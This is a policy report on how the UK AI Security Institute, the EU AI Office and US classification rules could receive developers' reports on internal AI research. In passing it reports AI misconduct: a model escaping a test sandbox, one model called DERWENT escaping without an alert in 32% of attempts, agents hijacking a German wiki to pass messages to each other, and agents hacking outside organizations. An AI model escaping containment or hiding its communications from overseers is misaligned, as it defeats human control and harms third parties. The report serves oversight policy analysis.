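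The institute published a report on the incident on August 4 and paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute then tightened internet access, began monitoring those tests in real time and reconsidered how it designs them. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, helped. By October 1 the institute could resume most of its testing.

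An office that receives trade secrets should monitor its most dangerous experiments before an accident shows the need. But the failure was in containing a model, which is different from keeping a document secret, and the incident report does not describe a leak of company information. Both sides' response was more encouraging. On October 23 Anthropic published a detailed analysis of its model's bad behavior, and the institute released its own investigation alongside it. Neither was required to publish, although staying silent would have been risky because outsiders had been harmed.

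### Access by agreement

Developers let the institute test their models voluntarily. In 2025 the British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which cover cooperation on safety and plans for using AI in public services. Such memoranda record what both sides intend to do, and neither can sue the other for failing to do it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute has no legal power to compel companies to share models and that only legislation could change this.

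In early September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that this was the first time the company had excluded the institute. Anthropic announced that it was limiting the model to "a set of U.S. organizations."

On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from the institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Officials wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, and a senior official gave the reason as "they're American companies." The request reportedly affected models the two companies had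 launched two days earlier, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

The administration reversed itself in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the first press reports of the request and the first reports of its reversal. The gap for Mythos 5.1 was about a month or more. The institute has since tested Mythos 5.2 before release, so access returned in practice.

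### What it has seen of internal research

On November 29 the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), raised automated AI research with the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Burnham read part of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and committee member Liam Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors wrote that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models," and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far the process would go, and whether AI could eventually build better AI with no human involvement.

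The passage Burnham read does not identify the evidence. It might come from private conversations with developers, but anyone could have drawn the same conclusion from OpenAI's own figures on research agents, published less than two weeks earlier.

The institute's published findings come mostly from testing models, so, like CAISI's tests, they do not show how a developer uses a model internally.

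One model in the December report, which the institute calls DERWENT, may have been further from release than the others. The institute has not disclosed who made it, and the code name suggests that at least one developer shared a model it did not yet want to discuss publicly. DERWENT was the newest model in the sandbox test, where it escaped without an alert in 32% of its attempts. But the institute could have measured these escapes without learning whether DERWENT was already writing its developer's training code.

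The institute could ask for that information now, and a developer could agree to provide it under the same voluntary terms. The December findings would be a natural occasion to ask. A company that wants help with its monitoring has a reason to describe how it uses the model, because the description would make the help more useful.

### Plans for a law

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but in office it has not given the institute legal powers over them. In October 2026 the government turned instead to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as hospitals and utilities. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would consider using the bill and the regime around it to get serious AI incidents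 and near-misses reported. It specifically mentioned AI systems that evade human oversight.

The announcement did not say who would have to file these reports or who would receive them. Under the bill as introduced, the operator of an essential service must report a serious cyber incident to its regulator and the NCSC, with a first notice due within 24 hours. If ministers added AI to that system, a hospital might have to report an agent that ran out of control on its network, while an AI lab might not have to report anything about its research. The institute would not automatically receive any of these reports. Ministers plan to consult the "operators who would need to deliver" the measures, which also suggests a focus on the services that use AI.

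Narayan said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary." In the same speech, he recalled that Britain's early laws on child labor in factories achieved little until 1833, when the state appointed four inspectors. With AI, Britain has done the reverse, assembling more than a hundred experts without passing a law that gives them access to developers.

Prime Minister Burnham is focused mainly on an international agreement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) calls on countries to accept that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Burnham wants a deal at the G20 in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Even with a deal, Parliament would have to pass a law before the institute could demand reports.

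A British reporting law might not cover models that run entirely abroad, just as New York's RAISE Act may not cover a model that runs entirely in other states. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there, so Parliament could cover developers that do frontier research in Britain. It could also make reporting a condition of selling models to British customers. That would give Britain leverage over companies whose best models run in American data centers, but a company could respond by keeping some products out of the country.

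### A growth agenda next door

The institute's stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It is therefore not itself charged with promoting AI, which makes it more independent than CAISI. But in July the government also created an AI Taskforce at the center of government to pursue growth from AI, and told the Cabinet Office to spread AI through the civil service. As a result, the officials responsible for the institute are also responsible for getting people to use the products it tests.

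Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, a role that included work on economic growth. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Narayan credits Leung with establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages the building of data centers. Leung is now the institute's vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser. The earlier arrangement gave the institute's scientists a colleague with direct access to the prime minister. It also meant that a warning about a company could reach someone who was working to attract investment from the same industry.

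The nationality of the companies helps somewhat. A British official has less reason than an American one to treat rapid progress at OpenAI as a national success, though Google DeepMind is a partial exception. But British officials do have a reason to stay on good terms with foreign companies that might build a data center in Britain. De Zoete and Burnikell's letter shows that the institute can still give a prime minister unwelcome news, and Burnham made the letter public within a day. But its passage on automated research did not name a company, and a warning about one that was about to announce a large British investment would be a harder test.

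Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the institute help British firms that audit AI systems. They cite a government estimate that this industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, and accept that ministers would have to widen the institute's mandate. The institute would then have an industry to promote, which would create a conflict of interest if it received a confidential report that embarrassed one of those firms.

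### Secrecy and contacts with intelligence

The institute works closely with the NCSC and with defense scientists, according to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. If a developer reported a suspicious intrusion, the institute could ask the NCSC for help while its own researchers studied the report's information about the model. Developers would report to a civilian research body, which should worry their foreign customers less than quarterly reports to an intelligence agency.

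Britain's Freedom of Information Act, which applies to the Cabinet Office, would give the reports reasonable protection, but it has no provision specifically for AI developers' reports. It has a strong exemption for information that a company supplies in confidence, if releasing it would let the company sue. Its exemption for trade secrets is weaker because officials must weigh it against the public interest. If Parliament made the reports compulsory, it would do well to add an explicit exemption for them, as California did.

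### Does voluntary access produce better information?

Developers have given the institute pre-release models with the safeguards off, and have let it publish unfavorable results. The institute cannot fine developers, and they benefit from its tests, which have found dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Companies can fix these before criminals find them. This resembles the exchange of safety information that Kolt and colleagues wanted. As at CAISI, adding the threat of penalties might make companies more guarded.

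This argument works best for models that are about to be released. The developer wants to find their flaws before the public does, and a good review from a respected government body helps to sell them. An unreleased model used for research has no customers, so the developer gains less by showing it to outsiders. The developer also risks more, because the model may be the main reason it is ahead of its rivals. A developer's openness about its products therefore may not predict how open it will be about its internal use of models.

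The other weakness of relying on goodwill became clear in September, when the institute lost access because of a decision in Washington, apparently not because of its own conduct or the companies' opinion of it. The institute would most need access if an American lab automated most of its research, but that is also when it would be most likely to lose it, because the White House might regard the details as a national advantage and ask the lab to keep them from foreigners, including allies.

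A British law could not solve this completely. If the US government formally banned a company from sending a report abroad, the company would have to break one country's law or the other's. But in September the White House only made a request, which companies had little reason to refuse because they had no duty to the institute. If British law had required them to report to the institute, they could have cited that duty to the White House.

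## The European Commission's AI Office

Unlike the British institute, the AI Office in Brussels enforces a binding law, the EU's AI Act of 2024, under which it supervises developers of general-purpose AI models. The office is part of the European Commission, the European Union's executive. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand these developers' documents, examine their models and fine them. The act applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. Lawyers disagree about whether the act also covers a model that a company uses only internally.

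### What developers send

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk." The act presumes that a general-purpose model has this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. According to the think tank CSET's summary of Article 55, the developer must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

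The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details. Signing it is voluntary, but regulators assume that a company following the code is obeying the act, so the company doesn't have to prove it another way. Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories send the office three kinds of document.

| Document | When it is due | What it could reveal about internal research |
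|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Within five business days of the company adopting or changing it | How the company decides whether a model's risks are acceptable |
| Model report | By the time the model goes on the market, with updates at least every six months for the company's most capable models, with some exceptions | How the company has used the model to build, oversee or evaluate other models |
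| Serious incident report | Two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, 15 for other serious harm | What went wrong, if an internal model caused the incident |

The model report comes closer to covering automated AI research than anything the three American states require. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) quotes the two relevant measures. A developer must describe the model's use "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models" and outline how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. These duties apply even if the company sees no catastrophic risk in the work.

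The code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, meaning a possible cause of harm, so signatories must test their models for it. The code separately names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A developer that found a model could automate much of the company's research might still judge the risk acceptable, but it would have to show the office its reasoning. In California, it could leave the subject out of its summary.

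The office may receive the model report late. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before releasing it. A model could do research for that long before the office received a report on it, and if the company never released the model, the office might never receive one.

Incident reports arrive faster. The deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of the incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The developer then updates the office every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). The code counts a model copying its own weights out of the company as a cybersecurity breach, even if nobody gets hurt. California's law might not require a report of the same event.

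### Does the act cover internal use?

The act covers an AI system when a company puts it into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union," but it covers a general-purpose model only when a company places it on the market. A developer could therefore argue that the act doesn't cover a model it never sells.

Pistillo answers by citing recital 97, part of the act's preamble. Under this recital, if a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. A research agent fits this description well, because it combines a model with tools, computing power and access to the company's code. Once staff start using the agent, the model inside it is covered too.

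Pistillo also considers a simpler argument, that using a model in one's own business counts as placing it on the market. Commission guidelines partly support this, since they list use in "internal processes" as an example. But this reading removes most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service, and Pistillo finds the argument from recital 97 more persuasive. If both arguments failed, the act could, oddly, cover a company's internal systems when they contained narrow, specialized models but not when they contained its most capable general ones.

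The developer's best reply comes from the same recital, which exempts a model used for purely internal processes if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo mentions this exemption only in a footnote, but a company's lawyers would probably start with it. They could argue that the agent speeds up research that people could do themselves. That argument weakens as the agent takes over more of the work, because a lab whose agents write most of the training code for its next product would struggle to call them inessential.

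The act also has two exceptions for research. One of them, Article 2(6), exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development." Most internal models would not qualify, because their developers also sell them or use them for other work. It is harder to say whether the exception covers a model that a lab trains only to do AI research, because the preamble distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research but the act defines neither.

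To fill the gap, Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals law, which treats research as scientific if it happens under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year. Work on improving a product or scaling up its production counts as product-oriented. By analogy, a small model trained to deceive so that researchers can study deception would be exempt, but a model that improves the lab's training process would not. The distinction is sensible, but courts don't have to adopt it. A company could point instead to the EU's data protection law, whose preamble describes scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded technological development.

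Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. Pistillo reads this exclusion as covering tests before internal use, but ending when staff start using the model for real work.

An American lab could argue that the AI Act doesn't cover an agent it uses only in California. However, the act also applies when people use a system's output in the EU, so the lab might lose that argument if it shared the agent's results with colleagues in a Dublin office.

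The Commission interprets developers' duties broadly. It told Tech Policy Press that they apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Under this interpretation, a company has to manage the risks of a model it eventually releases while that model is still in the lab, but it remains unclear whether the act covers a model that the company never releases. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on models still in testing, since the act is product legislation. The Commission could reduce the uncertainty by publishing guidance on research agents, though only the EU's courts can give a final answer.

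### How American developers have responded

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). When it signed, Google warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the reporting duties. Meta refused to sign and complained that the code went far beyond the act. It still has to obey the act, but it has not agreed to answer the code's questions about using models to build other models, so the office may have to ask Meta those questions directly.

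In May 2026, before the Commission could legally demand access to models, OpenAI said it would give the office access to GPT-5.5 and a version specialized in cybersecurity, according to Newman and Figueiredo (2026). A Commission spokesman said that talks with Anthropic were good but had not reached that stage, KFGO reported.

The company has been less consistent about incidents. It told the office about the attack on Hugging Face, even though the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it never released. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the act required that report but may not require reports of future incidents.

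Two other cases became public through outside researchers. OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki for two months and made about 18,000 posts, which they used to pass messages to each other. In September the Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the wiki but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The agents had also used RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI filed no formal report on that case, a Commission spokesman told Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which suggested that the company was reading its duty narrowly. (Euractiv also wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki, which conflicts with the Commission's earlier confirmation.)

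OpenAI can defend its reading of the code, because nobody has shown that the wiki posts caused measurable harm and the code sets no clear deadline for reporting an agent's harmless misbehavior. But the office would learn the most from such cases about how well a lab supervises its agents, and it relied on outsiders to notice this one.

### The first months of enforcement

The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers began. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who could disclose internal research that a company had left out of its reports.

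In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that hacked outside organizations. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or be delayed until January. Officially, the Commission was still assessing their replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

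These investigations could be the first real test of the dispute over internal use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The companies could argue that the incidents happened during tests, which Article 2(8) excludes. If the Commission won, it would have a much stronger claim to information about other internal models.

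The office's powers would help it follow up on the earlier example report, in which staff check only one in five of an unreleased model's results. If the act covers the model, the office could ask for records showing which results people checked. It could also commission an independent evaluation with access to source code, a power described in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. No American recipient can currently demand both the records and the evaluation. A company that refuses the office's requests could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

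The Commission can also require a company to reduce a model's risks and, in serious cases, to withdraw the model from the EU market. Withdrawal would achieve little if nobody outside the company can buy the model. An order to disconnect the model from the internet until the company fixes a safety problem might be more useful. The researcher Harshvardhan Pandit raised this measure with Soares.

The office prefers to begin with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those fail, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). That should make companies less afraid to answer honestly, though they know the same officials can later open a case.

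### Staff and expertise

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The safety team is a little smaller than the staff CAISI could fund, and much smaller than the British institute's technical staff. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI, who counted only about 35 people working on enforcement, wanted the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

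The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and it can bring in outside experts. Hiring its own experts is harder because the EU generally recruits only citizens of its member states, which rules out most American researchers and, since Brexit, most British ones. EU salaries also cannot match what the labs offer.

### Professional secrecy and espionage

Under the EU's founding treaties, EU officials have a duty of professional secrecy that bars them from disclosing confidential information about companies, even after they leave their jobs. An official who moved from the AI Office to a lab would therefore still have to keep its rivals' secrets. Article 78 of the AI Act also specifically protects trade secrets and source code, and requires the authorities that hold them to have adequate cybersecurity. Unlike California's law, it does not limit access to staff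 with a specific need to know.

The EU's public-records law also gives companies less protection than California's exemption. Officials can withhold a document if releasing it would harm a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest favors disclosure. A journalist could argue that the public needs to know how much of a lab's research runs without supervision. The Commission could probably still refuse during an investigation, but a company cannot be sure of that protection when it writes a model report.

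The EU has no foreign intelligence service because its treaties leave national security to the member states. An EU intelligence center analyzes what national services choose to send it. Like New York's financial regulator, the AI Office would need another agency's help to trace an intrusion to a foreign government.

### Promoting European AI

The office does poorly on independence because of its structure. It belongs to the Commission's digital policy directorate, which also funds AI research and supercomputers for European companies. About half of the office's staff work outside the compliance and safety teams, some of them on innovation. The code's stated objective also includes promoting the "uptake" of trustworthy AI.

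This mandate works differently from CAISI's because most frontier developers are American. European officials have little reason to welcome OpenAI automating its research, but they may be tempted to be more lenient with Mistral, the French developer, which also signed the code. An American lab might also worry that a detailed account of its research methods would help a European competitor. The secrecy rules forbid officials from passing it on, but the lab could still write shorter reports because of this worry.

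The greater pressure on the Commission may come from Washington. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price," as Soares reported. The commissioners who would have to approve a fine on OpenAI also negotiate trade with the Trump administration. The penalty could therefore be reduced or delayed even if the office's specialists proved that the company had hidden a dangerous internal model.

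## Security clearances and classified handling

Under US law, most developers' reports would be unclassified when the government received them. Officials may be tempted to classify them, because foreign intelligence services would like to know how American labs are automating their research. Classifying the reports would make them more secure, but it would also prevent some of the people best able to understand them from reading them.

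### Clearances, secure rooms and separate networks

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) divides classified information into Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on how much a leak could damage national security. The order was still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system from the National Archives.

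A security clearance is a government's formal decision that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. The Department of Energy has its own clearances, L and Q, because a separate law protects nuclear weapons data.

| Clearance | Where it applies | What the holder may receive |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Most US agencies | Information that could do "serious damage" if it leaked |
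| Top Secret | Most US agencies | Information that could do "exceptionally grave damage" |
| L | US Department of Energy | Ordinary Secret information, but nuclear weapons data mostly at the lowest level |
| Q | US Department of Energy | Nuclear weapons data up to Top Secret |
| Security Check | UK | Secret information, and occasionally Top Secret under supervision |
| Developed Vetting | UK | Top Secret information, regularly and without supervision |

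To read classified information, a person must have a clearance, sign a nondisclosure agreement, and have a need to know. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman, had a Top Secret clearance because he maintained computers, and he used it to read intelligence unrelated to his job. His superiors told him to stop but didn't remove his access. In 2023 the FBI arrested him for posting classified documents online.

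Classified information also has to stay in approved places. Officials read the most sensitive intelligence in guarded rooms where phones are forbidden, on networks separate from the public internet. A company needs a facility clearance to keep classified material, and a government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it for one. Investigators then look at the company's managers and any foreign owners. A developer without this clearance could send the government a report but could not keep a copy of a classified reply.

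State officials get their clearances through the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), under a 2010 executive order. The clearances are normally Secret, with Top Secret for particular cases. A governor can receive classified information without a background investigation, but this exemption does not cover staff. The Cal OES analysts who read AI reports would therefore need clearances. New York's financial regulator would first have to persuade a federal department that its AI staff needed them.

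British security clearances depend more on residence than on citizenship. Applicants usually need to have lived in the country for about five years for a Security Check and about ten for Developed Vetting. In its job advertisements, the UK AI Security Institute has generally asked for only a basic check, with a preference for people who could pass a counterterrorism check. The institute can therefore hire many experts whom an American intelligence agency could not.

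### How long a clearance takes

Employees of US defense contractors waited an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance in the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. Investigators took 97 of those days, and officials then took another 126 to decide. A Secret clearance took 197 days.

Those averages cover all cases. The first-quarter figures in ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) were lower, at 227 and 156 days, but they left out the slowest tenth of cases. Older figures are even less reliable. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that agencies underestimated the wait in much of the data they reported from 2020 to 2024.

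A recipient that hired AI experts might not have to wait eight months for them to start. About 80% of people going through federal vetting can start work after a preliminary decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, though only about half of agencies supplied data. The new hires could begin with unclassified reports while investigators finished vetting them.

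The number of pending investigations at the main vetting agency rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter. In September, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance (DiMolfetta, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, 2026).

People who already have clearances can start much sooner. Within the Pentagon, accepting an already vetted worker takes about two days. An agency in a hurry will therefore prefer a former military analyst to a researcher from an AI lab, even if the researcher would understand the reports better. Clearing new people is also slow compared with the pace of the research. OpenAI's estimate of how often its agents complete tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October 2026, which is less time than an average Top Secret clearance takes.

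### When the government can classify a company's report

Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify information only if the US government owns it, controls it, produced it, or had someone else produce it. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as weapons systems or scientific matters relating to national security, and an official must be able to describe the damage a leak could do. A company's account of experiments it ran on its own computers usually fails the first requirement.

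The test is less clear once a federal agency holds the report. The agency could argue that it controls its copy, or that the company produced the legally required report for the government. It would have a weaker claim over the same facts in the company's files, and even less basis for classifying a report that only Cal OES, a state agency, had received.

If a federal contractor's staff produce something they believe should be classified, they must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. The government could therefore classify a training method that a lab developed under a Pentagon contract, but not a similar method that a rival developed with private money.

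The order also bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. An agency could not lawfully classify a report just because it showed that a favored company had stopped checking its model's work. Nor can officials classify basic scientific research unless it is "clearly related to the national security." If a lab called a new training method basic research, an official could answer that a method giving the country a lead over China is clearly related to security, and would probably win that argument inside the government.

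Someone authorized to read the material could challenge the decision and appeal to a panel of senior officials. ISOO issued new procedures for the panel in August 2026. A safety researcher who had never seen the report would have little basis for a challenge.

### Nuclear data and secret patents

Two older laws let the government restrict information that private parties produced on their own. For the one on nuclear weapons, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) defines Restricted Data as all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing special nuclear material, or using that material to produce energy, except what the government has released. The Department of Energy can classify such data even if a private company generated it without a government contract. Only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can make that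 decision, in writing, and the department must announce it.

An AI training method would not qualify as Restricted Data, because it doesn't concern nuclear weapons or material, and under the regulation mathematics and basic science are generally presumed to be unclassified. But a capability report could contain Restricted Data if it quoted a model's detailed answers to test questions about bomb design, and those answers would not belong in an ordinary state filing system. The developer should give them to the Department of Energy and tell other recipients only that the test raised a concern.

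The other law covers patents. If an agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office must issue a secrecy order, which stops both publication and the patent, according to the office's notice in the Federal Register (2025). FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 such orders in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024, including 356 new ones. The government imposed 25 orders on private inventors in 2023 and none in 2024. FAS considers orders of this kind constitutionally suspect because they stop private people and businesses from speaking.

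Secrecy orders apply to inventions in patent applications, so a lab can avoid one by keeping its training method a trade secret, which labs have commercial reasons to do anyway.

Cryptography had a similar dispute in the 1970s, when university researchers began producing ideas that the NSA had once had almost to itself. In 1978 the NSA obtained a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, but dropped it within months after objections. The House of Representatives report *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) examined the problem across patents, cryptography and atomic data. Congress could pass a law treating some AI research like nuclear data. But nuclear weapons data comes mostly from government programs, while a ban on discussing training methods would restrict thousands of people in private companies and universities.

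### Sensitive but unclassified reports

Most federal copies of developers' reports would probably be controlled unclassified information (CUI), information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. Trade secrets can qualify. Readers need a lawful government purpose but no security clearance. The CUI label does not by itself exempt a document from the Freedom of Information Act, so the receiving agency would need to use one of that law's exemptions to withhold a report. These federal rules don't cover reports that a developer sends directly to a state, which state law would have to protect.

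Protected critical infrastructure information is a narrower category with stronger protection. Under a 2002 law, a company can voluntarily give DHS information about the security of systems such as power grids and hospitals, and ask for protection. The information is then exempt from federal and state public-records laws. Officials may generally use it only to protect infrastructure or pursue crimes, so a regulator could not base a fine on it.

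This would suit a developer whose model had found flaws in hospital software, but not most internal-use summaries. The law excludes information the government used its legal powers to obtain, and the share of experiments a model runs has little to do with the security of a power grid.

Officials also have to be careful about the software they use to read the reports, because an analyst at the receiving body might ask one company's model to summarize another company's trade secrets. ISOO (2026) issued guidance in March on using AI tools with both classified and controlled unclassified information. States could adopt a simpler rule for developers' reports and allow only models that run on the receiving body's own computers.

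### One report in three offices

Suppose a developer reports: "An internal model devised a training method that has doubled the pace of our research. The same model has found 30 serious flaws in software used by water utilities." The developer describes the method in a page and lists the flaws in an appendix. It sends copies to Cal OES, CAISI and the NSA.

The report is unclassified at first. CAISI then tests the model against classified information about cyberattacks, and the NSA learns from intercepted messages that foreign hackers are already using one of the flaws.

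| Material | Cal OES | CAISI | NSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training method | Staff with a specific need to know; no clearance required | Staff assigned to the report; no clearance required | Analysts assigned to the report |
| The list of flaws | The same staff, plus cybersecurity colleagues who need it | Staff assigned to the report; no clearance required | Analysts assigned to the report |
| Results of CAISI's classified test | Only officials with the right clearance and a need to know | Staff with the right clearance and a need to know | Analysts with a need to know |
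| The NSA's finding about foreign hackers | Probably nobody in full; cleared officials might get a Secret version | Staff with the right clearance and special access to intelligence | Analysts working on those hackers |

The developer's original report stays unclassified, so the analyst at Cal OES can still read it. But anyone who summarizes the NSA's finding must give the summary the same classification, so the analyst might never learn which of the 30 flaws mattered most.

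The order also allows officials to classify unclassified facts that together reveal something none reveals alone. If five developers each reported how much their models had sped up their research, a table of all five results could show how fast the country's AI research was moving, and an official could classify the table. CAISI's uncleared researchers could then read every report but not the comparison, which is the most useful document for judging whether one lab is taking unusual risks.

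The order partly addresses this problem by directing officials to put classified material in a separate addendum whenever practicable, if it makes up only a small part of a document. The NSA could confine its finding to an addendum and leave the rest of the analysis open to uncleared readers. Recipients should ask for an addendum from the start, because separating classified material from a finished document takes time and officials have little incentive to do it.

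In an emergency, an agency head may also disclose classified information to someone without a clearance when this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The NSA could use this exception to warn a water utility about an attack. It would be harder to use for the training method, since a faster research program may be dangerous without posing an imminent threat.

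### What clearances cost in expertise

Normally, only US citizens can get an American clearance. A noncitizen with rare skills can sometimes receive limited access, but not to Top Secret information. In 2022 the think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of leading AI researchers at US institutions had earned their first degrees in China and 37% in the United States. Those who have since become citizens may still face long investigations, because vetting officials look closely at relatives and contacts abroad.

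Most permanent federal jobs already require citizenship, which limits how many candidates CAISI would gain by keeping its reports unclassified. It could still consult outside researchers who are not citizens. A state office, by contrast, can generally employ anyone authorized to work in the country. If the reports became classified, California would lose that advantage and would also have to wait for DHS to clear its staff.

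The people who must act on a finding often work outside the government. Suppose the NSA concluded from classified sources that a developer's monitoring had missed an intruder. The developer's security chief might have a clearance, but the engineer who maintains the monitoring might not. The chief could tell the engineer to replace a component but could not explain why, so the engineer might replace the wrong one.

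Congress tried to reduce unnecessary secrecy with the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010, which the Congressional Research Service discusses in *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. The Act followed the 9/11 Commission's warning that excessive secrecy kept agencies from sharing information. Officials still have an incentive to overclassify, because releasing a real secret can end their careers, while classifying too much seldom has any consequence for them.

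### What hackers have reached in government systems

The case for tighter handling is strong too, because governments have a poor record of protecting sensitive information on unclassified computers. In May and early June 2026, hackers broke into the Homeland Security Information Network, which DHS uses to exchange sensitive but unclassified information with other governments and companies. The extent of the damage was unclear as of July, according to SC Media's *DHS investigating breach of intelligence sharing platform* (2026).

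The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) twice dismissed an intrusion into its information network as a false alarm before confirming the breach, according to DiMolfetta's *DHS network intrusion was twice ruled a false positive before breach confirmed* (2026). The Government Accountability Office is examining the case and was expected to criticize the department for telling Congress late, according to DiMolfetta's *Watchdog to examine summertime hack of DHS information network, other incidents* (2026). Private companies share information on the network, but nobody has shown publicly that the hackers took company secrets.

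Two earlier breaches are more relevant to developers' reports. In 2016 hackers got into the Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and read companies' earnings reports before publication. Authorities later said that traders had made more than $4 million from them. In January 2024 hackers got into a CISA system containing security plans and vulnerability assessments that the law required chemical plants to submit. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had copied the files, but warned that they might have seen them.

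The chemical plants' case is the closest comparison, since those companies were also legally required to describe their weaknesses to a government. An AI developer's report could be even more attractive to a spy. Model weights are enormous files, so a lab has some chance of noticing when someone copies them, but a training method may fit on one page that a spy could photograph or memorize.

Moving a report to a classified network would make it harder to steal, but the government body could also ask for less detail. If a new method doubles a developer's pace of research, officials judging the risk need to know about the speedup, what the model now does without supervision, and how often people check it. They rarely need the technical details required to reproduce the method. If they did, two or three of them could read those details at the developer's office without taking a copy.

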